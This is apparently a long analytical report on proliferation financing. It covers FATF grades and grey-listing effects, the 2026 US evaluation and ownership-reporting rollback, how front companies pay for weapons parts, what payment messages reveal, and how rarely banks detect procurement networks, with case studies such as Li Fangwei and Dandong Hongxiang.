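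The evidence on capital flows is more mixed. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, studied 89 emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017. They estimate that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP, a severe shock for most economies. But the FATF lists countries with weak institutions, and investors may have been leaving them anyway. They used a machine-learning method to choose which economic differences between countries to control for, which helps but can't account for a banking scandal or political crisis missing from the data.

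*The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) used records from SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. It found that grey-listed countries received up to 10 percent fewer payments from abroad, but the number they sent did not change, and there was little sign of an effect on trade. *Bank Secrecy in Offshore Centres and Capital Flows* (Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro, 2017) found no general effect on cross-border banking flows.

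These studies measure different things, so their results can all be true, but the IMF figure is probably at the high end. The SWIFT study comes closest to measuring what banks do, and it found a modest effect. It also found no change in outgoing payments, which trading companies make when they buy goods abroad. Grey-listing may well worry a government without much hindering the procurement networks that operate in its country.

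### The record on proliferation

The FATF (2025) reported in June that only 16 percent of the countries that it and its regional bodies had assessed showed high or substantial effectiveness on Outcome 11.

Dall and Keatinge give the most detailed breakdown. They collected the grades of all 118 jurisdictions whose evaluations the FATF and its regional bodies had published by 7 October 2021, a little over half of the jurisdictions committed to the standards.

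| Grade (law / practice) | Recommendation 7 | Immediate Outcome 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant / high | 13% | 2% |
| Largely compliant / substantial | 37% | 16% |
| Partially compliant / moderate | 30% | 32% |
| Non-compliant / low | 20% | 50% |

Half the countries had an adequate law, but only 21 of the 118 had a good grade for using it, and only the UK and the US had the highest grade. So at least 38 countries had an adequate law but did not apply it well. Part of this gap comes from timing, because the grades for the law (Recommendation 7) include improvements made after a country's evaluation, while the grades for using it (Outcome 11) do not. Thirty-one countries had raised their Recommendation 7 grade since their evaluation, and 24 of these had received a low grade on Outcome 11. Some of them may also have become better at applying sanctions since then without being reassessed.

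The 21 countries are about 18 percent of the total, so the share with good results was, if anything, slightly lower by 2025, after many more evaluations. This fits Dall and Keatinge's earlier observation that countries evaluated later got no better first grades on Recommendation 7, even though they had more time to prepare and could read the published reports on other countries. Assessors may have become stricter as they learned the subject, which would hide some improvement. But Dall and Keatinge found, when advising governments, that most did not act until an evaluation had exposed their own failings.

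Once that happened, many countries acted fairly quickly. In the Asia/Pacific regional body, the number of members with a non-compliant grade on Recommendation 7 fell from 14 to six after follow-up. In the body for eastern and southern Africa, where North Korea has raised money through diplomatic and trade contacts, the number fell from ten to six. Both regions received a good deal of outside help, including with drafting the laws.

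Governments also give proliferation less attention than terrorism. Recommendation 6 requires a very similar asset freeze for listed terrorists, so a country that has built one freeze could copy most of it for the other. But 40 of the 118 countries received a lower initial grade for the proliferation freeze than for the terrorist one, and only seven received a higher grade. Dall and Keatinge attribute this partly to the FATF's earlier start on terrorist financing, which it had worked on since 2001, and partly to officials knowing more about terrorism.

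The threat of listing does little to correct this. Fifty-nine of the countries in the study had a low grade on Outcome 11, while the grey list has held roughly two dozen at a time in recent years. A country can evidently fail on proliferation and stay off the list if the rest of its system is good enough. A government with few staff and an upcoming evaluation would be sensible to work on money laundering first.

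### What Outcome 11 leaves out

Under the FATF's Outcome 11, authorities in an effective system identify the parties on the UN lists, deprive them of resources, stop them from raising, moving or using funds for proliferation, and cooperate to prevent evasion. But assessors cannot observe payments that no bank noticed, so they grade countries mainly on what they can check.

A good grade is thus evidence that a country has a working system for applying UN financial sanctions. It does not measure how many procurement networks the country's banks have found or what share of illicit purchases they stopped. A country may have frozen no assets because its screening is useless or because no listed party has ever held money there, and assessors have to judge which from the surrounding evidence. Like Recommendation 7, the grade also leaves out purchases that break only an export control. The 16 percent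 figure is the share of countries that apply a list of names well, not the share that can catch weapons buyers, and some of the grades behind it are many years old.

### The United States in 2026

The 2026 US evaluation is a useful test because the US runs some of the world's most aggressive sanctions programmes but lets people form companies with very little disclosure. According to Pycraft (2026), whose commentary *FATF US evaluation 2026* quotes the evaluation at length, the visit ran from 9 to 27 March. The plenary adopted the report in October and the FATF published it on 1 December.

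The assessors gave the US a high or substantial grade on nine of the eleven outcomes, including Outcome 11. They gave it a low grade on Outcome 4, on supervision outside the financial sector, and Outcome 5, on the transparency of company ownership. The FATF's summary lists sanctions among the country's strengths. In the previous evaluation, FATF's *United States' measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2016), the assessors gave the US a high grade on Outcome 11 and noted that it had frozen large volumes of assets through its sanctions programmes.

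Overall, US grades have not changed much in ten years. The US had good grades on eight outcomes in 2016, though the FATF has since revised some of them. For technical compliance, it now has one of the top two grades on 30 Recommendations, two fewer than in 2024. The report supports both the US Treasury's November press release, which presented the result as recognition of an effective system, and PYMNTS's *Global Watchdog FATF Presses US on Corporate Transparency Gaps* (2026), an article in a payments trade publication that led with the failures.

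The US received a low grade on Outcome 4 because its lawyers, accountants, estate agents and company-formation agents remain outside the full anti-money-laundering rules. In many countries, anyone who sets up a company for a client must identify the client and report suspicions. In the US, a front company can be formed without anyone having a comprehensive duty to do this, so the first business required to ask serious questions may be the bank where the company opens an account.

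The United States was also rated low on Outcome 5 in 2016, and Congress did respond. The Corporate Transparency Act, which became law in January 2021 over President Trump's veto, required most companies to tell FinCEN who owned or controlled them. Reporting began on 1 January 2024, and domestic companies filed about 15 million reports before FinCEN exempted them in March 2025. FinCEN made the exemption permanent in August 2026, according to *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster. Only certain foreign companies that register to do business in a US state must still report, and they need to report only their non-American owners.

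This leaves an easy way around the rule. A Hong Kong trading firm that registers in Delaware as a foreign company may have to name its owners, but if the same people form a new Delaware company instead, they report nothing. The assessors noted that the rule now reaches an estimated 11,667 foreign companies a year, while it was originally meant to cover 32 million companies. They also found that state registries generally do not collect ownership information.

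FinCEN also plans to delete the information it holds on US persons, and has asked the National Archives for authority to dispose of the exempted companies' reports. It cites privacy and information security, and many commenters on the 2025 rule had asked for deletion. These are real concerns with a database of home addresses and identity documents. But after deletion, an investigator looking into a suspicious American company in 2028 would be unable to check any report it had filed on who owned it in 2024.

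The good grade for sanctions is compatible with the low one for ownership because investigators can often find out who is behind a company once they have a reason to look. According to the assessors, American authorities can identify companies' owners in complex investigations, but scattered information and slow access limit their ability to do so systematically, including in sanctions-evasion schemes. A bank usually has no reason to investigate an unremarkable customer. It can ask the customer who owns it, but it has few independent records to check the answer against.

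The FATF has placed the US in enhanced follow-up and given it three years to complete its roadmap. One action on the roadmap is to end the exemption for US persons, which FinCEN had made permanent less than four months before the report came out. Pycraft points out that enhanced follow-up is not the grey list, and foreign banks are unlikely to treat the US as they might treat a small listed country, because they need access to dollars. After the low grade in 2016, Congress took more than four years to pass an ownership law, and domestic companies had to report under it for less than fifteen months.

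## How do weapons buyers pay, and what can a bank see?

A front company is useful to a weapons buyer largely because it can open a bank account. In the cases governments have published, buyers mostly pay through such accounts by ordinary bank transfer, often in dollars. The transfer message includes the names of the two companies and the amount, but it does not have to identify the goods or the person who will use them. The bank that holds the front company's account can ask its customer about both, but a correspondent bank further along the chain can usually ask only another bank.

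### Four ways to hide a buyer

The FATF's June 2025 report on sanctions evasion sorts the schemes that governments described into four methods: using intermediaries, hiding beneficial ownership, using virtual assets (cryptocurrency and similar tokens) and exploiting shipping. It does not estimate how common each method is, and a single scheme often combines several. The report came out before the UN sanctions on Iran returned, so it treats its Iranian cases, like its Russian ones, as evasion of national sanctions, though a front company works in much the same way whichever law it is evading.

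Intermediaries are firms, usually in third countries, that stand between the seller and the real user. In 2022 a Portuguese company tried to export motors suitable for drones, using a freight forwarder in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and a retailer in Kazakhstan. Portuguese authorities suspected the motors were going to Russia, where the retailer had strong commercial ties. The company dropped the sale when the authorities asked about the destination. In 2023 it exported other security and defence goods, probably also to Russia, through firms in Serbia and Hong Kong. The payments were bank transfers, and a bank would have seen a European exporter with customers in several trading countries. Intelligence and customs officers uncovered the scheme.

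Hiding beneficial ownership can work on a very large scale. In May 2020 US authorities unsealed charges against more than 30 people who had allegedly worked for North Korea's UN-sanctioned Foreign Trade Bank. According to the indictment, they ran covert branches abroad and moved at least $2.5 billion through US correspondent banks, using more than 250 front companies in places such as Austria, China, Kuwait and Thailand. When a trading partner became suspicious of one company, the defendants set up another. They used coded payment references among themselves so that headquarters in Pyongyang could track which company had paid for what, and they put false destinations and end users on contracts and invoices.

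Virtual assets help raise and move money, but suppliers of physical goods generally want ordinary currency. In April 2023 the US charged a Foreign Trade Bank representative who had allegedly worked with two over-the-counter traders, brokers who exchange cryptocurrency directly with their customers. The traders allegedly turned stolen cryptocurrency into dollars and sent them to front companies in Hong Kong, which bought goods such as tobacco and communications devices for North Korea. Because the theft took place outside the banks, a Hong Kong bank handling the purchase might have seen a trading company receive money from one firm and pay another, with no sign that the money came from stolen cryptocurrency.

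Shipping schemes mainly hide where goods come from or go to. Crews repaint a ship's name, switch off its tracking signal or transfer cargo to another ship at sea. Singapore charged a man with conspiring to supply North Korea with about 12,260 tonnes of gasoil, a diesel-like fuel, on seven voyages of the tanker *MT Courageous*. Six deliveries were ship-to-ship transfers, and the last was at the North Korean port of Nampo. He allegedly paid for fuel from the account of a company he directed, received payments into the account of another, and falsified company documents. His banks could examine those accounts, but no bank can see the cash that North Korean ships often pay for transfers at sea.

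### Li Fangwei's dollar payments

Li Fangwei, the supplier of missile parts also known as Karl Lee, controlled a network of industrial companies in eastern China, including LIMMT Economic and Trade Company. His customers included Iran's Defense Industries Organization and Aerospace Industries Organization, according to the court papers in Iran Watch's *Verified Complaint and Superseding Indictment Against Li Fangwei* (2014). A 2009 indictment in Manhattan, reported by DefenceTalk, alleged that LIMMT had sold graphite, tungsten copper, high-strength aluminium alloys and maraging steel (a very strong alloy) to Iran's military. These materials have civilian uses but can also go into rockets and centrifuges.

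The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers US sanctions, listed LIMMT in 2006 and Li himself in 2009. Any US bank that recognised either name then had to stop the payment. Li avoided this by using other names. The Manhattan prosecutor's 2009 announcement, reposted by the Criminal Law Library Blog, lists many aliases. Li also went by Patric, Sunny Bai and David Li. Some of the company's aliases began with "LIMMT", which screening software should catch, but others, such as Ansi Metallurgy Industry, had no obvious connection to LIMMT.

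In April 2014 the U.S. Department of Justice announced federal charges against Li. Prosecutors alleged that he had used front companies for more than 165 transactions in U.S. dollars since 2006. These totaled over $8.5 million, an average of only about $52,000 each. Some were sales to Iranian companies and others to companies in the United States. Li was a fugitive, so no court had tested the allegations.

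Judging from the prosecutors' account, an Iranian purchase probably worked this way. An Iranian company ordered the metal from Li, and one of his front companies received the payment in its account at a bank in China. Because the price was in dollars, the payment passed through an account that the Chinese bank, or another bank in the chain, held at a US bank, and each bank saw a different part of the deal.

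The front company's bank in China had the best chance of noticing the link to LIMMT. Many of the front companies used LIMMT's address or a close variant, and a bank normally records a company's address when it opens an account. The bank could have compared that address with OFAC's list, or noticed several metal traders in the same office. US sanctions did not generally require a Chinese bank to turn away a Chinese customer in China, but a bank that ignored them risked losing its access to dollars.

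The US correspondent banks did have to apply OFAC's list, but they knew much less about the companies. They would have seen a front company's name and perhaps its address. OFAC often publishes addresses along with names, so software that compared both might have flagged the company. If the address was a large office building, the software would also have flagged other companies there.

When the customer was an American company, its own bank had even less to notice. The bank saw a US business paying a Chinese metals supplier, and nothing in the payment pointed to Iran. The Justice Department did not name any of the banks or allege wrongdoing by any that held the correspondent accounts.

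The US government could not seize the front companies' deposits in China, but US law allows it to take an equivalent sum from a foreign bank's account in the United States if there is probable cause to believe the bank holds forfeitable money overseas. It seized more than $6,895,000 this way, under warrants issued in December 2013 and April 2014. The risk of such a seizure gives a foreign bank a financial reason to care about a customer like Li, even where its own government does not forbid the business.

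OFAC also added eight more of Li's front companies to its list, but this did not stop anyone from registering another. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Xiangjiang Qiao* (2023), an indictment of one of Li's associates, describes payments to a company that was not on the list. Qiao worked for Sinotech Dalian, which OFAC had listed in 2014 as part of Li's network. Prosecutors say he arranged to sell isostatic graphite, which has uses in missile production, to an Iranian buyer. Two payments for the graphite, $6,255 in September 2020 and $8,840 a year later, went from a New York account to an account in China in the name of Lexing International Trade, a front company for Sinotech Dalian.

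Those are ordinary sums for a small import. The New York bank would have found no match for "Lexing" on OFAC's list, and it had no obvious reason to connect the company with Sinotech Dalian. The prosecutors call the buyer a "purported" Iranian entity, which suggests the order may have been part of an undercover operation. If so, the payments are good evidence of how Qiao collected money but not of how real Iranian customers paid him.

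Krzyzaniak, in *Karl Lee's Network Lives On*, raises the possibility that the network continues without Li's active involvement. The Institute for Science and International Security (2024), a nonproliferation research group, recommends, based on the Qiao case, that banks monitor international transfers more closely and that entities linked to sanctioned people and companies face more routine audits. The audits look more promising, because auditors could start from Sinotech Dalian and look for companies that shared its staff or address, while banks would have to pick out a $6,255 payment to an unlisted Chinese trading company from all their other transfers.

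### An invoice to Iran, a payment from the Emirates

The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *2026 National Proliferation Financing Risk Assessment* (2026) describes a later case, brought in April 2025, against two Iranians and an Iranian company accused of buying parts for military drones. They allegedly posed as representatives of companies in the UAE and Belgium, using an email address that misspelled the UAE company's name, a different kind of clue that a bank might miss.

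A company in China sold the defendants motors and invoiced a company in Iran, but at least three shell companies in the UAE paid the invoices through correspondent accounts in the United States. The defendants used two of the same shell companies to pay another Chinese supplier for pneumatic masts, which are used to operate Iran's Mohajer-6 drone.

One company received the invoice, and another, in a different country, paid it. Anyone who saw both the invoice and the payment would have had good reason to ask questions. The seller had both, and its bank could have seen both by asking for the invoice. The US correspondent banks would have seen only a UAE company paying a Chinese one. The mismatch would not have proved anything by itself, because companies sometimes pay each other's bills for legitimate reasons, such as being part of the same group.

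The UAE and Hong Kong appear often in payments linked to Iran. The U.S. Treasury cites an October 2025 FinCEN analysis of Iran's "shadow banking", the exchange houses and foreign companies that move money for the country outside normal channels. Suspected Iranian shell companies in FinCEN's data sent about $4.2 billion, 89 percent of it from accounts in China that Hong Kong companies operated as non-residents. The shell companies received about $4.3 billion, 72 percent of which went to those in the UAE. A bank can use these figures to set a risk score, but not to identify a weapons buyer, because an enormous amount of legitimate trade also passes through both places.

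### What a payment message contains

Since November 2025, ISO 20022 has been the standard format for cross-border payments between banks on the SWIFT network. It replaced an older format with much less room for structured data. When a company pays a foreign supplier, the main contents of the payment message are as follows.

| Information | Must the sender include it? | What it shows about the purchase |
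|---|---|---|
| Payer and payer's bank | Yes | Which company is paying, possibly a front |
| Recipient and recipient's bank | Yes | Which company gets the money, possibly a middleman |
| Amount, currency and settlement date | Yes | The size of the payment |
| Transaction references and who bears the charges | Yes | Nothing about the goods |
| Ultimate payer and ultimate recipient | No | Anyone else behind the payment, if the sender names them |
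| Purpose code | Only where local rules require it | A broad category, such as a purchase of goods |
| Remittance information | No | Up to 140 characters of free text, or structured invoice details |
| Regulatory reporting | Only where local rules require it | Whatever the country concerned asks for |

The format does not require the sender to give a customs code for the goods, their technical specifications or their end user. The "ultimate recipient" is the person owed the money, who may have no connection with the end user. A payer can describe the purchase in the remittance information, but many businesses enter an invoice number there, such as "INV 20417", which lets the seller match the payment to a bill but doesn't show the bank what was bought.

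The payment message format has room for more information, particularly in the structured invoice details. But the customer supplies that information, and few banks can check it. A buyer who lies to an exporter about the end user could easily lie in a payment message too. The false entry could still help an investigator later, because it ties a named company to a false statement on a particular date.

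### The bank in the middle

A correspondent bank works mostly from the payment message. Suppose a company in Sharjah, in the UAE, pays a motor manufacturer in Shenzhen in dollars. The Sharjah company's bank has met the customer, holds its registration papers and can see years of its payments. The manufacturer's bank knows what the manufacturer makes. The New York bank handling the payment between them knows neither company, because its customer is the bank in Sharjah.

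The chain can be longer than this. A small bank with no account in New York may send its dollar payments through a larger foreign bank that has one, an arrangement called nesting. If the New York bank asks what the motors are for, the question and the answer must both pass through the two banks between it and the trading company. The New York bank earns only a few dollars in fees on the payment, so it can't justify asking many such questions.

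Correspondents used to see even less. Until November 2009, the payer's bank could send the payment instruction directly to the recipient's bank and settle through a correspondent with a separate message that named neither customer, so the correspondent saw only a transfer between banks. SWIFT then introduced a version of the settlement message that includes the customers' details. Li's alleged dollar transactions began in 2006, so some may have passed through US banks without his front companies' names, though the charges do not show how the banks settled them.

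However, a large correspondent bank sees payments from many banks at once. A Chinese bank might have known a lot about one of the Foreign Trade Bank's front companies and nothing about the others. A New York bank that processed payments for thirty of them could have noticed that they paid the same suppliers, or that a new company took over an old one's business within days of the old one's last payment. The New York bank would be looking for a network rather than a single suspicious customer, and it would do much better if someone gave it a name to start from.

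Under the standard advice, correspondent banks should examine the banks they serve more closely. After the UN sanctions on Iran returned, the Treasury suggested that American firms assess how exposed their correspondent relationships were, especially in high-risk countries, and prepare for Iran to use more front companies. A New York bank can reasonably ask a bank in Sharjah how it checks the owners of trading companies. That improves the checks at the bank that knows the customer, but the New York bank still cannot see what is in the shipment.

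### When a bank sees the shipping documents

Banks get much more information from some kinds of trade, such as those paid by letter of credit. The buyer's bank promises to pay the seller once the seller presents certain documents. These usually include an invoice, a packing list, and a transport document such as a bill of lading, and may include a certificate of origin or an insurance certificate. Bank staff check the documents against the terms of the credit and against each other, and can refuse to pay if they find a conflict. Letters of credit suit sellers who do not trust a foreign buyer to pay, and buyers who want the seller to show evidence of shipment before the bank pays.

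A case from the UAE shows what such documents can reveal. In 2021 a company in a free zone there applied for permits to export inverters worth about $25,000 to a high-risk country. Inverters control the speed of electric motors, including those in centrifuges, and these were on the UAE's export control list. According to the FATF, the country's nuclear regulator noticed that the bill of lading and the sales document disagreed about the seller and the country of origin. Investigators found that the bill of lading was forged and the supposed seller mainly traded in nuts. The authorities seized the inverters and froze three of the company's bank accounts, which held about $9,500 in total.

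A permit office spotted the conflict in this case, but a bank handling a letter of credit could have spotted it too. Most letters of credit follow rules published by the International Chamber of Commerce, under which banks deal with documents, not goods. Banks normally have five banking days to check whether the papers appear on their face to comply. If the forger had made the papers consistent, the bank would probably have paid. The FATF also describes schemes in which the buyer changes the transport documents after the ship has left and redirects the cargo, so a bank that had examined the original documents would have approved a shipment that went to the wrong country.

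In open-account trade, the seller ships the goods and sends an invoice, and the buyer pays by bank transfer, often 30 to 90 days later. Open-account trade is cheaper and quicker than a letter of credit, so it suits companies that trust each other or belong to the same group. The seller and buyer usually do not give their banks the trade documents.

Most trade is done without a letter of credit. The Committee on the Global Financial System, a group of central bankers, estimated in *Trade finance: developments and issues* (2014) that letters of credit covered about one-sixth of world trade, and all bank trade-finance products about one-third. The rest was mainly on open account, with some payment in advance. The estimate uses figures from around 2011 and covers all trade, so the share for weapons procurement could be quite different. A front company with a new name might have to offer a letter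 of credit or pay in advance before a manufacturer would supply it. It would have good reason to pay in advance, because the bank would not need to examine shipping documents.

A bank can still ask for an invoice when a customer makes an ordinary transfer, but the customer can alter it. In June 2025 US prosecutors charged the founder of Evita, a cryptocurrency payments company, who had allegedly moved about $530 million through the US financial system, mostly for foreign customers who paid in digital tokens. He repeatedly told banks that the company had no business in Russia. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's account of the indictment, he also digitally whited out the names and addresses of Russian customers on invoices. One payment was for a server subject to US export controls. A bank ought to question an invoice with no buyer's name, but it might not notice if a forger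 had substituted another name.

### Why a description of the goods is rarely enough

A truthful description on Qiao's invoice might have been "isostatic graphite", a dense graphite that manufacturers also use for electrodes and furnace parts. Countries coordinate their export controls on missile technology through the Missile Technology Control Regime. It covers graphite for rocket nozzles and similar parts only if the graphite has a density of at least 1.72 grams per cubic centimetre and grains no larger than 100 micrometres, and is big enough to machine into pieces of specified sizes. Even then, a bank would need a data sheet, and someone who could read it, to tell whether a block qualified.

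A customs code would not show a bank whether goods are controlled either. Countries sort traded goods under a common numbering system designed mainly for tariffs and statistics. Its heading for artificial graphite includes both controlled and uncontrolled material. If the payment message carried that code, a bank could pick out payments for graphite, but most of them would be for legitimate industrial uses. The code might still help narrow a search if the bank already had doubts about the customer.

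Indian customs officers met a similar problem in 2020 with a ship bound for Pakistan. The shipping documents misdeclared its cargo of autoclaves, which are heated pressure vessels that can coat and insulate missile motors. The FATF reports that the bill of lading helped link the importer to the National Development Complex, which works on Pakistan's long-range missiles. Hospitals also use autoclaves, to sterilise instruments, so even an accurate declaration would not have shown what these machines were for, and Indian experts had to certify their purpose. In this case the recipient's name was at least as useful as the description of the goods.

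Even full specifications may not be enough to tell whether a sale is legal. The same graphite may need no licence for export to one country, need one for another and be forbidden to a particular buyer. An exporter has to know the item, the destination and the end user, and may already hold a licence that the bank has never seen. A bank that knew only the item could therefore block lawful sales of sensitive goods and let through an illegal sale of ordinary ones.

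### Attempts to collect more

The FATF's Recommendation 16 sets out the information about payers and recipients that must accompany a transfer. In June 2025 the FATF revised the standard to make this information more consistent. For cross-border payments of more than 1,000 dollars or euros between individuals, the new rules require a name, address and date of birth. They also clarify which firm in a payment chain is responsible for the information, and require checks that can reveal when a recipient's name does not match the account. Countries have until the end of 2030 to implement the changes, and the FATF consulted on guidance for them in 2026.

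Better address data could help banks detect a network like Li's, whose front companies shared an address with a sanctioned firm. Account-name checks are aimed more at fraud and mistaken payments, and a front company would pass them because the account is in its name. The revised Recommendation 16 does not require payment messages to include a goods code, a licence number or the name of an end user.

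US banks must keep certain details of transfers of $3,000 or more and pass them along with the payment. In October 2020, FinCEN and the Federal Reserve proposed lowering the threshold to $250 for transfers that begin or end outside the United States, and explicitly applying the rules to cryptocurrency. FinCEN withdrew the plan about six years later, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*.

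The lower threshold would have made little difference to the purchases described here. Qiao's two payments, $6,255 and $8,840, were well above $3,000, and Li's averaged many times that. A lower threshold might have helped more with money-raising schemes, such as North Korean technology workers sending home their pay in small amounts. The cryptocurrency provisions might have helped too, since some of these workers ask to be paid in cryptocurrency.

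## How well have banks detected procurement networks?

In cases where governments have explained how a procurement network was found, someone other than a bank usually noticed it first. Banks have been more useful once investigators gave them a name to look for, and their records have helped prosecutors work out who paid whom. Banks have also reported billions of dollars in suspicious transfers linked to Iran, but most of that money moved among oil traders and shell companies, and the totals do not show whether any parts were kept from reaching Iran. No one knows how many illicit purchases there were, so the share that banks catch cannot be calculated.

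### What counts as catching a network

Claims about detection often treat four results as the same: a blocked payment, a report that leads to a new case, a report that helps an existing case, and a payment trail that investigators reconstruct afterwards.

A bank blocks a payment when its software matches a name on a sanctions list, or when staff refuse a transfer that looks wrong. The buyer can try again through another company, so a blocked payment does not necessarily stop a shipment. Banks can recover money quite well when somebody complains quickly. According to FinCEN's review of the 2025 fiscal year, its programme for victims of online fraud received reports of $362.6 million in losses, and its partners froze about half. A fraud victim knows something has gone wrong and wants the money back, but in a procurement payment the seller gets paid and the buyer gets the goods, so neither has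 a reason to call the bank.

Supporters of bank monitoring usually hope that a bank's report will open a case by leading investigators to a company the authorities weren't already examining. More often, a report helps an existing case. For example, a customs officer who suspects a trading company might search for its name and find that a bank reported it two years earlier. The report may be valuable, but no one saw its importance until the officer suspected the company.

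FinCEN's review has figures for both, although they cover American financial crime in general. Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, opened 11.7 percent of their cases that year because of a filing under the Bank Secrecy Act, the law that requires suspicious activity reports. In 88.6 percent of all the cases they opened, the main subject had at least one such filing. So for every case that began because of a filing, there were six or seven others where a filing existed but the investigation began for another reason. About a fifth of the subjects with filings had no suspicious activity report, only routine paperwork such as reports of large cash transactions.

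The share of cases that begin with a bank is probably lower for weapons procurement, where the payments look more like ordinary trade.

Investigators can also reconstruct a payment trail from the records of a bank that suspected nothing. In July 2013 Panama stopped and searched the *Chong Chon Gang*, a North Korean ship carrying Cuban weapons under sacks of sugar. Investigators traced the ship's Panama Canal fee, about $72,000, to Chinpo Shipping, a small company in Singapore. Chinpo's bank records, which investigators examined only because of the search, showed that it had made 605 transfers worth about $40 million for North Korean clients since 2009.

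Banks are much better at finding people whose names they already have. Under section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act, FinCEN can send the names of suspected terrorists and money launderers to nearly 14,000 financial institutions, which search their accounts for matches. In the 2025 fiscal year, FinCEN sent 6,883 names and received 64,259 positive responses, or more than nine for each name.

### The case collections

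The FATF published its first study of the subject, the *Proliferation Financing Report*, in June 2008. The report described how networks used front companies, brokers and ordinary trade finance, based on a small set of cases from member governments. It also listed warning signs for banks, such as a customer whose order does not fit its line of business.

Brewer's *Study of Typologies of Financing of WMD Proliferation* (King's College London, 2017) gathered a larger collection of about 60 cases from sources such as court papers and UN expert panel reports. Most were connected with Iran or North Korea. Brewer used the cases to sort warning signs by how strongly each pointed to proliferation. He gave high ratings to cash or gold payments for industrial goods, industrial purchases from a personal account, and a buyer and seller who share an address or telephone number. A bank has a fair chance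 of spotting these. He also rated the presence of export-controlled goods highly, but a bank that sees only an invoice number can make little use of that sign.

Both studies are limited as evidence about detection because they describe only networks that were caught, which may have been the careless ones. They also have no comparison group of lawful traders, so they cannot show how often an innocent company shares an address with its supplier or orders something unusual. Their lists of warning signs can still help an analyst who already suspects a company, but finding that company among millions is a different task.

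Neither collection can provide a detection rate, because both omit undetected cases. Published cases can show who noticed a scheme first, when governments disclose it. In the following four cases, it was not a bank. The supplier noticed first in the Norwegian laboratory case of 2006. Portuguese intelligence and customs officers uncovered the drone-motor scheme, the UAE's nuclear regulator spotted the forged papers for the inverters, and Indian customs found the autoclaves. The last three cases come from the FATF's June 2025 report, which updated the older collections with newer schemes.

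Four cases are a very small sample, and governments tend to publish cases that reflect well on their own officers. US law also forbids banks and officials to reveal that a suspicious activity report exists, so the indictment in a case that began with one will normally leave it out. Banks have therefore probably started more cases than the public record shows, but nobody outside government can tell how many more.

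### Dandong Hongxiang

A leak has partly revealed the banks' part in one large North Korean case. The case involved Dandong Hongxiang Industrial Development, a trading company in Dandong, a Chinese city across the Yalu River from North Korea. Its main owner, Ma Xiaohong, did a great deal of business with North Korea, much of it openly. Such trade was not in itself illegal in China. Ma's problem was that Korea Kwangson Banking Corporation backed some of the deals. The US Treasury had put that bank on its sanctions list in August 2009 for providing services to Tanchon Commercial Bank and another sanctioned company.

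US prosecutors filed charges under seal in August 2016 and unsealed them that September. They alleged that Ma and three colleagues had set up or acquired front companies in places such as Hong Kong, the British Virgin Islands and the Seychelles. When a North Korean buyer wanted goods, Kwangson financed or guaranteed the purchase, and one of the front companies paid the supplier in dollars from an account in China. The US correspondent bank saw an offshore trading company paying for ordinary commodities, with no mention of Kwangson.

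According to the Justice Department's announcement, the scheme ran until September 2015, and the US banks neither detected Kwangson's involvement nor blocked the payments. Kwangson therefore kept its access to dollars for six years after the bank was listed. Prosecutors did not accuse any of the US or Chinese banks of wrongdoing, but they asked a court to order the forfeiture of the money in 25 Chinese accounts.

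The US banks had detected some of the activity, however. In 2020 a group of news organisations published the FinCEN Files, a leak of suspicious activity reports. NBC News found reports of more than $174.8 million in payments with North Korean links, which banks including JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon had cleared over several years. Ma's network appeared in the leak. Bank staff had noticed companies with hidden owners and no obvious business, and bursts of transfers in round sums.

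These are signs of money laundering, and the staff were right to be suspicious. But their reports came too late to stop the payments, which had already gone through, in some cases years earlier. The reports could still help an investigation, including as evidence, and one may have started it, though neither the leak nor the charges establish that.

Outside analysts learned a good deal about the same business without bank records. C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, and the Asan Institute for Policy Studies in Seoul combined customs data with company registrations in *In China's Shadow* (2016). They found that Ma's wider group did $532 million of trade with North Korea between 2011 and 2015. They also found exports of four products with possible military or nuclear uses in the trade records, including aluminium oxide and a tungsten compound.

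The analysts could see descriptions of the goods, which the correspondent banks mostly could not. They could also trace shareholders and directors across companies. But they began with companies that traded with North Korea, a much smaller group than all of a New York bank's customers, and their trade data could not show that a particular shipment went to a weapons factory. The dollar payments in the criminal charges and the sensitive goods in the customs data came from different parts of Ma's business, so the case is better evidence of how a listed bank reached the dollar system than of how banks miss weapons parts.

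### Fifteen billion dollars, and how many parts?

The newest figures on bank reporting concern Iran. On 23 November 2026, FinCEN announced that it had identified about $14.7 billion of financial activity potentially linked to Iranian shadow banking between January 2025 and August 2026. According to Newsroom America's *Treasury's FinCEN Flags Nearly $15 Billion in Potential Iranian Shadow Banking* (2026), the largest route, at about $2.6 billion, ran from banks in mainland China to banks in the UAE. About $981 million went to the UAE from Singapore and about $922 million from the UK. The companies involved worked in industries including oil, shipping, investment and technology procurement.

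*Nearly $15 billion in possible Iranian 'shadow banking' flagged by US Treasury* (Hilotin, 2026) describes the $14.7 billion total as an estimate of potentially linked activity, not seized funds. In a separate action on the same day, the Treasury sanctioned more than two dozen Iranian exchange houses, front companies and key personnel, according to U.S. Treasury's *Operation Economic Outcast Disrupts Iran’s Global Shadow Banking Networks*. Those sanctions do not mean that the government froze the $14.7 billion.

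FinCEN's previous analysis, *Iranian Shadow Banking* (2025), gives a better idea of what such a total contains. It found about $9 billion in 2,027 transactions during 2024, averaging roughly $4.4 million each. FinCEN started with suspicious activity reports and with other reports from US banks on their correspondent transactions, then removed transactions whose Iranian links it could not corroborate. In some cases FinCEN itself had made the connection to Iran, so even the $9 billion does not measure what banks recognised on their own. Some reports arrived as late as July 2025, more than six months after the last payment.

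The money passed through accounts at US banks. Only about $413 million of it, or 5 percent, involved companies that might have been buying export-controlled technology for Iran. These companies were mainly in Oman, Hong Kong and China. They received most of their money from shell companies and sent it almost exclusively to electronics and technology firms, which is a plausible pattern for a procurement network. One company in Oman received about $30 million from two Hong Kong shell companies in three months. But FinCEN does not report what any of them bought, whether the purchases were illegal or whether anyone stopped a delivery.

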